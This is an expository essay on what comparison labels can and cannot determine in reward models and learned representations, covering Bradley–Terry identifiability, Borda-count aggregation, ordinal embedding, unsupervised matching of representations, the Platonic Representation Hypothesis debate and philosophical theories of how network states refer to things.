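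The choice between these two models may not matter for a reward model that scores complete answers. Knox and colleagues note that the two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, have predictable results and end the task. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. In a longer conversation, an answer can affect what the user asks next, so the two models could make different predictions.

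### Separating reward from attention and defaults

Even if everyone agreed about which answers were better, raters might overlook differences or favor an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proved in July 2026 that choices alone cannot separate these influences. The proof uses log odds, which for a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between two scores. Xing's model is

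log odds of choosing a over b = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that a rater would find after careful thought, and the nonnegative β measures how closely the rater attends to that difference. (This β is unrelated to the β in direct preference optimization.) The default η covers any tendency to choose *a* regardless of its reward, for example because it comes first or looks more familiar.

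Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, which is a log odds of 1. All four of the following explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward difference Δ | Attention β | Default η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters notice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, and raters lean toward A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B is better, but raters lean strongly toward A | −1 | 1 | 2 |

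Collecting more choices between A and B would measure the 73% more precisely but wouldn't favor any row. The same is true for any number of items, because the model can reproduce the data exactly with any rewards and any levels of attention if the default for each pair is set to the observed log odds minus βΔ.

This argument allows a different default for every pair, but researchers can often restrict the defaults. For example, if raters favor whichever answer they see first, showing each pair in both orders would reveal the effect. Xing's second result is more informative because it assumes there are no defaults. Even then, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair fit the choices, since attention can differ from pair to pair and make up for a reward gap of any size. The choices fix the order of the items but not the distances between their rewards. Skalse and colleagues could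 recover the distances because they assumed that the same formula, with the same amount of noise, applied to every comparison.

When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few raters notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing argues that the second case is the dangerous one because it would include subtle misbehavior.

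Some rater defaults, such as consistently favoring concise answers, fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In this example, each answer's score will be its reward multiplied by the raters' level of attention, plus a bonus for being concise. The scores will predict every choice correctly, so testing them on more choices by the same raters would not reveal the bonus.

Other distortions do leave evidence. If each answer has a single score, the log odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log odds of A over C. Attention that varies between pairs generally breaks this rule. Xing tested the rule on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. In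 simulations where a single set of scores generated the votes, this part averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than one simulation in a hundred.

The misfit in those votes was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also cause it, so it is not evidence of limited attention in particular. But it does suggest that a single number per model can't fully explain these votes.

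### One score for people who disagree

When raters disagree, there may be no shared reward to recover. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry score fitted to their comparisons ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread equally over all pairs and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

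Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B wins the most comparisons overall and gets the highest score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives scores of about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

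The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. With only three scores to adjust, the model can't also match the result of every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that a best solution always exists, but this doesn't affect the order of the scores.

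The order of A and B therefore depends on C. Without C, A would have beaten B by 0.55 to 0.45 and scored higher. So an answer's score reflects which other answers the developers happened to include, as well as the answer itself and the people who judge it.

This kind of reversal can happen even without disagreement. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and a majority makes the right choice for every pair. But raters notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other two differences. If the log odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C more often than A does.

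In the example with two groups, whether B should come first depends on how much people care, which their rankings don't show. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 10 and 5. The average value is 5.5 for A and 9.45 for B. Now suppose the larger group's values are 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group's are 0, 1 and 0.5. The averages are then 5.5 for A and 1 for B, but the comparisons are the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, for this reason, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of average values.

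One published example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need it, but each choice counts equally in the comparisons, so training would lead the chatbot to mention the grants less. But giving more weight to strong preferences could let a few people with extreme views dominate.

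The scores follow the order of average values if individual judgments vary around the average in the same way for every answer and independently between answers, with some mild restrictions on the variation. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet these conditions because opinions about the grants vary much more than opinions about other content.

Borda counts also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with two groups, suppose the 55% who prefer A claimed to rank B last. A would then come first with 1.10, ahead of C with 1.00 and B with 0.90. A score learned from those labels would reflect the raters' strategy as well as their opinions.

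The same theorem covers one person who applies different standards at different times, or a developer who combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. If the reward model isn't given the standard behind each label, the standards act like groups of voters. The score then has a precise mathematical description, but "quality" is not an accurate name for it.

### Rankings of distances

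Some labels rank distances instead of items. A person might judge that color a looks closer to color b than to color c. Ordinal embedding is the task of finding positions for the items that fit such judgments. Rotating, reflecting or shifting all the positions together, or enlarging them by the same factor, leaves every judgment correct. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) notes that the positions can therefore be recovered only up to these changes, called similarity transformations. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026), summarizing earlier results, explains that as the number of items grows, comparisons of distances are enough to recover everything else about their positions in ordinary space.

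Judgments of order can fix positions precisely when there are many items, but not when there are few. Three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line produce the same answers as items at 0, 1 and 10, because in both cases the middle item is closer to the first than to the last. Each answer places an item on one side of the midpoint between two others. When many items are spread throughout a region, the midpoints are close together, so an item has little room to move without crossing one.

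*Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) divides the problem into two parts: how many comparisons are needed to infer the results of all the others, and how precisely the full set of results determines the items' positions. It proves the best possible bounds for items on a line and explores higher dimensions with computer experiments.

Enlarging or shifting positions on a sphere of radius one would move them off the sphere, so at best the labels leave only rotations and reflections undetermined. Contrastive training leaves the same freedom under the strongest assumptions. But the labels for a face-matching network contain much less information. They place two photographs of Ana closer together than a photograph of Ana and one of Ben, but don't record whether Ana looks more like Ben or like someone else. The theorems about ordinal embedding require comparisons of that second kind as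 well, so they don't apply to these labels.

Noise in the answers can fix the scale here, as it does for scores. In *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019), the probability of each answer depends on the difference between two squared distances. Doubling all the positions would make the predicted answers more consistent, so the consistency of the actual answers determines the scale. As with the Bradley–Terry model, this works only if the assumed link between distances and errors is correct.

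The same idea can help recover a score, which is a position on a line. Kaufmann and colleagues rank comparisons by strength of preference, so a strong preference between two answers implies a larger gap in score than a weak preference between two others. Under reasonable assumptions, such rankings fix the score up to an added constant and a change of scale, without requiring a particular formula for noise.

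People seldom report how strong their preferences are, so the method uses signs such as response time. People often decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. Because some people are slower than others, the method compares times only within similar groups, such as judgments by the same person. In tests with simulated response times, it performed as well as the standard method while using 61% to 83% as much data.

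Xing found some support for this in an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits, which is still very little. The task also had a correct answer, unlike many choices between chatbot responses.

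Rankings of distances can't replace ordinary preferences, because they don't determine the direction of the scale. Three answers scored 0, 1 and 3 have the same gaps between them as if they were scored 3, 2 and 0, so comparing gaps can't show which end of the scale is better. A single reliable preference between two of the answers would determine the direction.

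## Whether the pattern of similarities shows which item is which

Comparison labels don't determine the axes of an embedding or the order of a classifier's outputs, but rotating the axes or reordering the outputs doesn't change how similar the items are to one another. This pattern of similarities is sometimes distinctive enough to show which item is which. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) shuffled the outputs of digit classifiers and used the similarities among them to work out which output stood for which digit. But he needed to compare them with a second pattern whose items were already named. Even when only one matching between two patterns fits, the items don't necessarily refer to anything.

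### Searching for the best matching

Unsupervised alignment matches the items of two structures using only the relations within each. Suppose a map shows three towns as unlabeled dots, and a separate table lists the distances between Ashby, Barton and Corley. If Ashby is 20 kilometers from Barton and 30 from Corley, and Barton and Corley are 40 apart, only one way of labeling the dots fits the table. But if Ashby is 30 kilometers from both of the other towns, which are 20 apart, two labelings fit. They put Ashby on the same dot but swap Barton and Corley.

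When two structures have exactly the same pattern of similarities, the number of perfect matchings between them equals the number of automorphisms of either one. A triangle with three different side lengths has one automorphism, an isosceles triangle has two, and an equilateral triangle has six. Classes related only by "same" and "different" are like the corners of an equilateral triangle, because any two of them are equally different.

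Measured distances rarely agree exactly, so researchers look for the matching with the smallest total mismatch. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in one structure and D′ gives the distances in the other, the mismatch of a matching π is the sum over all pairs of

(Dᵢⱼ − D′_π(i)π(j))².

Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. Each term depends on where π sends two items, so the best partner for one item depends on the partners of all the others. A computer can check all 3,628,800 matchings of ten items, but twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

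Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport makes the search easier by allowing an item to be split among several partners. If Γᵢₖ is the share of item i that goes to item k, the method minimizes the sum over all i, j, k and l of

(Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Shares can change gradually, so a computer can improve a matching in small steps. But it may stop at a matching that no small step improves, even though a much better one exists.

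The best matching can also be wrong. Suppose Ashby is actually 30 kilometers from Barton and 31 from Corley, but errors on the map make these distances 31 and 30. The matching with no mismatch then swaps Barton and Corley. A single best matching is therefore good evidence only if it fits better than every other matching by more than the measurement errors.

### Identifying shuffled outputs

Lässig trained classifiers to recognize the handwritten digits in MNIST. Each network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten outputs, one per digit. He trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and 1,000 with dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the hidden units at each training step. He left another 1,000 untrained, with their random starting weights.

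Each output unit has 50 incoming weights. Lässig treated these as a vector and calculated how closely each pair of units' vectors pointed in the same direction, which gave a table of similarities for each network. He shuffled the units so that their positions carried no information. He averaged the tables of five networks whose unit order he knew to make a reference table. For each of ten test networks, he then tried every possible order of the units and kept the one whose table was closest to the reference.

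He also trained a second network, a decoder, to predict one unit's digit from a shuffled table. He trained it on 800 classifiers and tested it on 200 others. Random guessing would get 10% right with either method.

| Training of the classifiers | Units identified by matching | Units identified by the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

For a dropout network, the correct order was much closer to the reference than any other order, whereas for a standard network, many wrong orders were nearly as close. The two trained groups recognized digits about equally well, so a classifier can be accurate without having a distinctive pattern of similarities. Lässig suggests that dropout forces units for similar digits to rely on the same features, which gives those units similar weights.

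Identification depended on the whole pattern of similarities. The decoder's accuracy fell substantially when it received only the target unit's similarities to the other units, without the similarities among those others. Lässig also repeated the matching with fewer units from the dropout networks. With only two units, the matching procedure chose the right order half the time, the same as guessing. The similarity between two units is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish them. The advantage over guessing grew as he added units and reached a factor of ten with all ten.

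The pattern did not depend much on the network's design. A reference made from networks with one arrangement of hidden units also worked well for networks with other arrangements. A decoder could also distinguish networks trained on digits from networks trained on the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones.

In another experiment, a decoder used the weights leading out of the inputs to estimate how far each input pixel was from the center of the image. It explained 84% of the variation for standard networks and 70% for dropout networks. Because pixels on the left and right edges are equally far from the center, the experiment doesn't test whether the weights distinguish left from right, which is the kind of choice Nelson and colleagues regard as arbitrary.

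Lässig is interested in consciousness. He argues that if brain states alone determine experience, the state of seeing a red square cannot equally well be the state of seeing a green triangle. He measures ambiguity by how much uncertainty about an item's interpretation remains once we know the representation, which is zero when identification is perfect. The 38% for standard networks implies only that this uncertainty has fallen by at least 12%.

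One objection is that the matching procedure is an outside decoder, like the program that turns a file into a picture. Lässig replies that his decoders find structure rather than impose it, since the same patterns recur across networks and designs. He seems to be right about the patterns but not about the names. If he had swapped the names "4" and "9" in all five reference networks, the search would have found an equally close match for every test network and labeled each unit that responds to fours "9", and nothing in the test networks would have shown that the names were swapped.

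These networks learned from class labels, and Lässig leaves open whether training without them would give the same result. It plausibly could, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result. Pair labels treat all ten digits alike, but a handwritten 4 usually looks more like a 9 than like a 0. A classifier trained on pairs might therefore make some of its units more similar to each other than to the rest, even though reordering the units doesn't change its loss. A reference pattern could then replace the labeled images that Zhang and colleagues used to match outputs to digits, but somebody would still have to name the items in the reference.

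### Matching colors

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compared people's judgments of 93 colors with those of two older OpenAI language models. The participants, 426 with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness, rated how different two colors looked on a scale from 0 to 7. The models rated the same pairs from hex codes, such as #FF0000 for pure red. The researchers averaged the models' answers over five runs.

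They also calculated distances in two standard color spaces. RGB describes a color by its amounts of red, green and blue, while LAB is meant to reflect differences that people perceive. The table compares each set of distances with the ratings from people with typical vision. A random matching would get about 1% of the colors right.

| Source of the distances | Correlation | Colors matched correctly |
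|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green color blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The correlation is computed with the correct pairing of colors between the two structures already given. It measures whether colors that people rate as very different are also far apart in the other structure. Matching has to find the pairing, which is much harder. If two structures both place reds far from blues but arrange the individual reds differently, the correlation can be high even though the individual reds can't be matched. This may be why LAB had nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but a matching rate close to chance.

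The researchers ran the search 500 times, starting from random matchings and using different settings, and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They used the color names only afterward, to score it. For GPT-4, results with small mismatches also tended to have high matching rates. Without that tendency, choosing by mismatch would not have led to the right pairing.

The failed matches show that two structures can be about the same things even if no method can match them by their patterns. People with red-green color blindness rated the same 93 colors as everyone else, and each point in LAB stands for a color by definition.

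GPT-4's 91.4% is weaker evidence about reference than it seems, because the hex codes identified the colors it was judging, and its training text presumably included many descriptions linking such codes to color names. A program without the codes could then recover the pairing from GPT-4's ratings. Kawakita and colleagues note that the participants and probably most of the training text came from an English-speaking background, which could have made the match closer. They also say it is unclear whether GPT-4 represents colors internally as people do, because they compared its answers and not its activations.

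### Matching images to words

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to pair classes of images with class names by directly matching the internal vectors of image models and language models, most of which had been trained separately. They used no image-caption pairs to do this. For each class, they averaged the image model's vectors for its photographs, and separately averaged the language model's vectors for several phrases containing its name. They then looked for the matching that best preserved the distances between classes.

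With ten classes, it was possible to find the best matching by checking every possibility. Most pairings of an image model with a language model did better than the 10% accuracy expected by chance. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, was the best image model on average. It reached 80% on CIFAR-10 with one language model. With another, it matched all ten classes correctly on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but different photographs.

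Matchings that only came close to the best one got most classes wrong. In one comparison of search methods on ten classes, two methods always found the best matching and named every class correctly. Gromov–Wasserstein transport never found it and named only 33.5% of the classes correctly, although its matchings had less mismatch than random ones.

Larger tests used up to 100 classes, but the researchers had to use the true pairing to select subsets whose image and word patterns agreed well. The matching was accurate for many such subsets of fewer than 40 classes. This shows that matchable subsets exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find them without the true pairing. Schnaus and colleagues add that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may appear in text but not in pictures, and that symmetries can make several matchings equally good.

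In these tests, averaging the photographs by class also required knowing which ones belonged together. A final experiment on CIFAR-10 instead used k-means to sort the images into ten groups without labels, then matched the groups to the ten class names. The best combination of models classified 51.1% of the images correctly, and the worst 26.8%.

Schnaus and colleagues therefore named the images without any labeled photographs. Hsu and colleagues showed that a network trained on pair labels can sort CIFAR-10 far more accurately than this method did. Using blind matching to name that network's outputs might therefore produce fewer mistakes, but Schnaus and colleagues did not try it. Even if it worked, the words would come from the language model, and English speakers had settled what "ship" and "frog" refer to before that model was trained.

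### Whether models are converging

Matching works only if different models learn similar patterns. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and models are recovering the things that cast them.

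Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain the idealized argument behind it. The world consists of events, and every event has exactly one counterpart in each medium, such as one picture and one word. How strongly two events go together is measured by

log( P(a and b) / (P(a) P(b)) ).

If rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of scenes, they would occur together in 1% by chance. If they actually occur together in 5%, that is five times the chance rate, and the natural log of this ratio is 1.61. This number is the same for pictures and words because both correspond one to one with events. Contrastive training pushes the dot products of vectors toward these numbers, so with unlimited data an image encoder and a text encoder should differ only by a rotation or reflection.

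Real texts and images don't correspond one to one, since the caption "a dog" fits millions of photographs. Ramidi and Scharp also object that many texts and images are not observations of the world. The hypothesis therefore depends mainly on measurements of how similar real models are.

One measure is the overlap between nearest neighbors. For a given photograph, researchers list the ten closest photographs and the ten captions closest to its caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 0.3. Global measures, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare all the pairwise similarities at once. Both kinds of score were higher for more capable language models.

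Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that model size can inflate such scores in two ways. Larger models have longer vectors, and for a fixed number of examples, even unrelated sets of long vectors get a positive CKA score. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score tends to rise with the number of comparisons, even if none of the layers are related.

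They corrected for both effects by calibrating the scores. They shuffled the pairing between photographs and captions many times and repeated the whole calculation for each shuffle, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, then

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. For example, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if τ is 0.30, and zero if τ is 0.45.

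The test used 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 combinations of image and language models. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them or on the global pattern. Calibration removed most of the evidence that global agreement grows with size, but it did not show that models disagree globally.

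In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up two differences. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, directly or through other items, and then counted the links that two models shared.

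After calibration, all 204 combinations shared more of these links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally grew with model size, as it did for neighbors. But agreement weakened sharply when the lengths of the shared links had to match too. You and colleagues tested three strictness settings, in which a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for 0.91, 0.39 or less than 0.0001 of a full match. The global score fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value, respectively, and the local score fell almost equally fast. Some decline is inevitable when the test gets stricter, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the growth with model size also faded, which is more telling.

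Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the shared links reveal much about global structure. The shortest set of links that connects all the items always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbor. About 88% of the links that the models shared were of this kind, so the new measure mostly repeats the local one.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the global trend disappears after calibration. The CKA score expected by chance depends on how many directions a layer's vectors spread over, so calibrating the highest score over all layers can subtract too much from larger models' scores. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead and prepared the vectors as the original study did, the direction of the trend did not change. They conclude that global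 convergence remains an open question.

Even the agreement on neighbors depends on what share of the collection counts as neighbors. Shi and colleagues report that Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses when the collection grows but the number of neighbors stays at ten. Ten neighbors are the closest 1% of about a thousand items but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires models to agree on much finer distinctions. The overlap stays more stable if the number of neighbors grows with the collection.

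Blind matching would also be harder if two representations agreed only on which items are neighbors. Suppose four items form two close pairs, with a distance of 1 inside one pair and 2 inside the other, and four slightly different distances of about 10 between the pairs. The distances allow only one matching. But if we know only that each item's nearest neighbor is its partner, we can swap the items within either pair or exchange the two pairs, which gives eight matchings. Longer lists of neighbors rule out more possibilities but still contain less information than distances. All these studies of convergence start from the known pairing of photographs and captions. Like the color correlations, their scores don't show that anyone could find the pairing from the patterns.

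### From a unique matching to reference

Suppose a set of unnamed items matches a set of named ones in exactly one way. If we conclude that each unnamed item refers to whatever its partner refers to, our conclusion depends on which named set we chose.

Three vectors at distances of 2, 3 and 4 match the towns of Ashby, Barton and Corley in only one way, with one unit standing for ten kilometers. They also match three wines in only one way if tasters rate the differences between the wines as 2, 3 and 4. So a unique match doesn't show whether the vectors represent the towns or the wines. A close match is less likely to be accidental for 93 colors, which have 4,278 distances between them. But by Newman's objection, any 93 objects stand in some relation with the same pattern if we can define the relation however we like.

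A matching is therefore informative only once someone has chosen which things to compare and by which relation. Kawakita and colleagues chose 93 colors and people's ratings of how different they look. Once these are fixed, a unique matching rules out every permutation of the colors except the identity, just as fixing the meaning of "better" does for a complete ranking. Distances can thus identify individual items in a way that "same" and "different" labels cannot.

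Lässig grants that his measure of ambiguity assumes a context, including the task and the dataset. He considers this a practical limitation because the decoder could identify the dataset from the pattern. But the decoder had only two datasets to choose between, and the researcher had labeled the training networks by dataset, so the result is far from showing that a pattern alone is enough to identify what it represents out of everything in the world.

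Even with the right comparison, matched items may not refer to anything. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" has almost the same place among English words as its translation has among Portuguese words. Both are close to words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. A program could match the two words and the pictures, although there are no dragons for them to refer to.

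Even if one of two matched items refers to something, the other may not refer to the same thing. In Putnam's example of a distant planet, the best matching would pair the planet's word "water" with the one on Earth, although the two arguably refer to different liquids. A philosopher who thinks that content depends only on what is inside the head could reply that the two words have the same content. That may be true of their conceptual role, and Lässig's experiment supports the idea that a role can be distinctive, but the words would still differ in reference.

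Similar patterns can also fit different kinds of referent. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which a person warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both in room-temperature water, which feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. This suggests that words such as "hot" may describe how people represent the world rather than how it is. Similarly, an item that matches red in people's ratings might represent a property of surfaces, the experience of seeing red or the hex code. The distances would be the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the matching which one the item represents.

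A matching can still be good evidence about a model. Suppose colleagues of the people in a face network's photographs rate how much those people resemble one another. Suppose also that only one way of pairing the people with regions of the network's sphere makes the ratings match the distances between regions. The most likely explanation is that the ratings and the distances both come from the same faces. A researcher who has never seen Ana could then predict which region her photographs fall in, and check the prediction with one of them.

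The ratings supply names without changing the network, as the labeled images did for the digit classifiers. Vectors can also match named things without having any link to them. Three random vectors might happen to lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from one another, and they would match the towns just as well as vectors learned from a map. But the random vectors probably wouldn't refer to Ashby, Barton and Corley, since the towns had no part in producing them and nothing uses them to navigate.

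## What connects a trained representation to things in the world

An internal state needs more than a matching pattern to refer to something. Philosophers have proposed that its referent might come from a causal link through the inputs, a function that training selected for, a pattern of relations that the system uses, or the history of the words in the training text. Each of these can rule out some referents for a face network or a reward model. But comparison training often leaves more than one candidate, and for a reward model it seems to make the raters' choices a stronger candidate than the quality of the answers.

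### Links through the inputs

A network's internal state carries information about Ana if a photograph that produces that state is more likely than average to show her. Suppose she appears in 1% of a company's photographs but in 99% of those whose vectors fall in a certain region of a face network's sphere. A vector in that region carries a lot of information about her, even though no training label named her. Informational theories hold that a link of this kind, perhaps with further conditions, gives a state its content. These theories also apply to reward models, where a high score carries some information about accuracy if accurate answers tend to score higher.

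Photographs of Mount Everest don't land in Ana's region, so such a link rules out wild reinterpretations unless Putnam's "just more theory" response succeeds. But light from Ana's face first reaches the camera's sensor, the sensor's readings become pixels, and the encoder turns the pixels into a vector. The region carries information about every step, and the pixels are the closest to the vector. A photograph of Ana's twin with exactly the same pixels would get the same vector. So information alone doesn't explain why the region stands for Ana rather than a kind of image.

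A reward model receives only text, just as an image model receives only images. Whether an answer gives the right dose of a drug depends on the drug, but the model's score can respond to accuracy only through features of the text and whatever its weights already encode about drugs.

Another difficulty arises when two properties always occur together in training. Suppose Ana wore the same green glasses in every training photograph and nobody else wore a pair like them. A network that detected only the glasses would get all her pairs right. Ranking labels can have the same problem. Suppose raters compared medical answers by checking them against a textbook that was right about every question they checked. The preferred answer in each pair would then be both the more accurate one and the one that agreed better with the textbook.

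Philosophers call two properties coextensive if exactly the same things have them. Ana's face and her glasses are coextensive only in the training data, so a new example can include one without the other. An engineer could photograph Ana without her glasses, or score answers to a question that the textbook gets wrong. These tests show what the model responds to but, as with the dogs and coyotes, they don't settle whether a region that follows the glasses represents the glasses correctly or Ana incorrectly. Other properties are coextensive in every possible case. Every polygon with three sides has three angles, so no example could show which of the two properties a "triangle" unit represents.

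### Learning words from a child's recordings

Contrastive training can also link words to objects. Vong and Lake (2022), in *Cross-Situational Word Learning With Multimodal Neural Networks*, modeled an experiment in which people see several objects and several made-up words at a time, without being told which word goes with which object. If "Toma" appears in two trials and the same colored balls appear in both, "Toma" probably refers to the balls. Correct pairings lower the network's contrastive loss more than wrong ones do, because they recur more consistently. The network learned the pairings in a single pass through the trials. It failed at some tasks that require mutual exclusivity, such as inferring that a new word names the new object rather than the familiar one beside it.

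That network's image encoder had already learned from the named categories in ImageNet. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, instead trained an image encoder only on video from a camera that one child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and supplied 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. Contrastive training then pulled the representations of frames toward those of the words people were saying at the time.

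To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and had it choose the closest of four images. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would get 25%.

| Model | Frames from the child's video | Objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6 | 34.7 |
| Same, with shuffled pairs | 26.7 | 25.6 |
| Same, with a random image encoder | 38.0 | 23.4 |
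| CLIP | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Classifier trained on named images | 81.6 | 90.7 |

The control with shuffled pairs is the most informative about reference. It used the same frames and utterances but matched each frame with an utterance from a different moment, and accuracy fell almost to chance. The model could therefore learn the link between words and things only because people often talked about what was in front of the child.

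The test doesn't show exactly what the model's vector for "ball" stands for. A model could choose a ball over a kitchen, a cat and a car by detecting round shapes or the part of the floor where the child usually played. Accuracy was much lower on images with a white background, which removes the usual surroundings, but that test also used 64 words instead of 22, and some of them were rare in the recordings. A model whose vector stood for one of Quine's alternatives, such as stages of balls, would pass every version of the test.

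Later studies have extended the result. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children and trained separate models on each child's recordings. For all three children, the models learned links between words and objects that carried over to other videos, other children and other kinds of image. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports successful learning from a single pass through the video in its original order, which is closer to a child's experience than repeated passes through shuffled data.

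*Objects Before Words* (2026) addresses cases where the named object is out of view when somebody mentions it, or hard to pick out in a cluttered scene. The method tracks possible objects through a short stretch of video around each utterance and matches the words to the tracked objects. It improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the 2024 model on a 15-category version of the test. But because the method starts by dividing the scene into lasting objects, it already favors balls over stages of balls, so its designers have built in part of the answer to Quine's question.

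### What training selected for

Functional theories tie a state's content to what the state is for. A frog snaps its tongue at small black flying things. The habit survived because most of those things were flies, which are food, so the frog succeeds when it catches a fly and fails when it catches something else. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes this example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On Shea's account, a system's task depends on which outcomes helped to create or maintain its behavior, whether through natural selection, the survival of one organism or learning from feedback. This gives a standard of error that information alone does not provide.

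Training on comparisons is a form of learning from feedback, so we can ask which outcomes it reinforced. In a face network, training kept changes that brought photographs of the same person closer together. Two photographs of Ana taken from different angles may have few pixel values in common. They were labeled "same" because Ana was in both, so she helps explain why the network came to put them close together. This is a reason to think that the region where the network puts her photographs represents her and not a pattern on the camera's sensor.

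The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for an encoder trained on crops of unlabeled images. The label "same" means that a program made both crops from one image, and it would be the same whatever the image showed. The task is to match images, so on this theory there is no reason to think the representation refers to anything beyond the image. These are inferences from Shea's account, which Williams applies only to language models.

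The glasses are a harder case. If a clerk made the labels from employment records, the glasses had no effect on them, and every "same" label was due to Ana. Yet the network may have learned to detect only the glasses. Similarly, the frog detects small black flying things, but its task is to catch flies. By analogy, the region would stand for Ana, and the network would make an error whenever somebody else wore her glasses. A theory that let the region represent only what the network detects would have trouble counting any response as a mistake. Still, some people will find it strange that the region could represent a woman whose face makes no difference to the network's response.

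Williams compares two stages in training a language model. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, and feedback depends only on which word came next. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it and most go on writing "Warsaw". A model that also continues with "Warsaw" still succeeds at its pretraining task, although it now gives the wrong capital. In the next stage, feedback comes from a reward model trained on the judgments of raters, who often assess how helpful, honest and harmless the answers are. Williams argues that this selects against false answers because they are false, so the task can become giving true answers.

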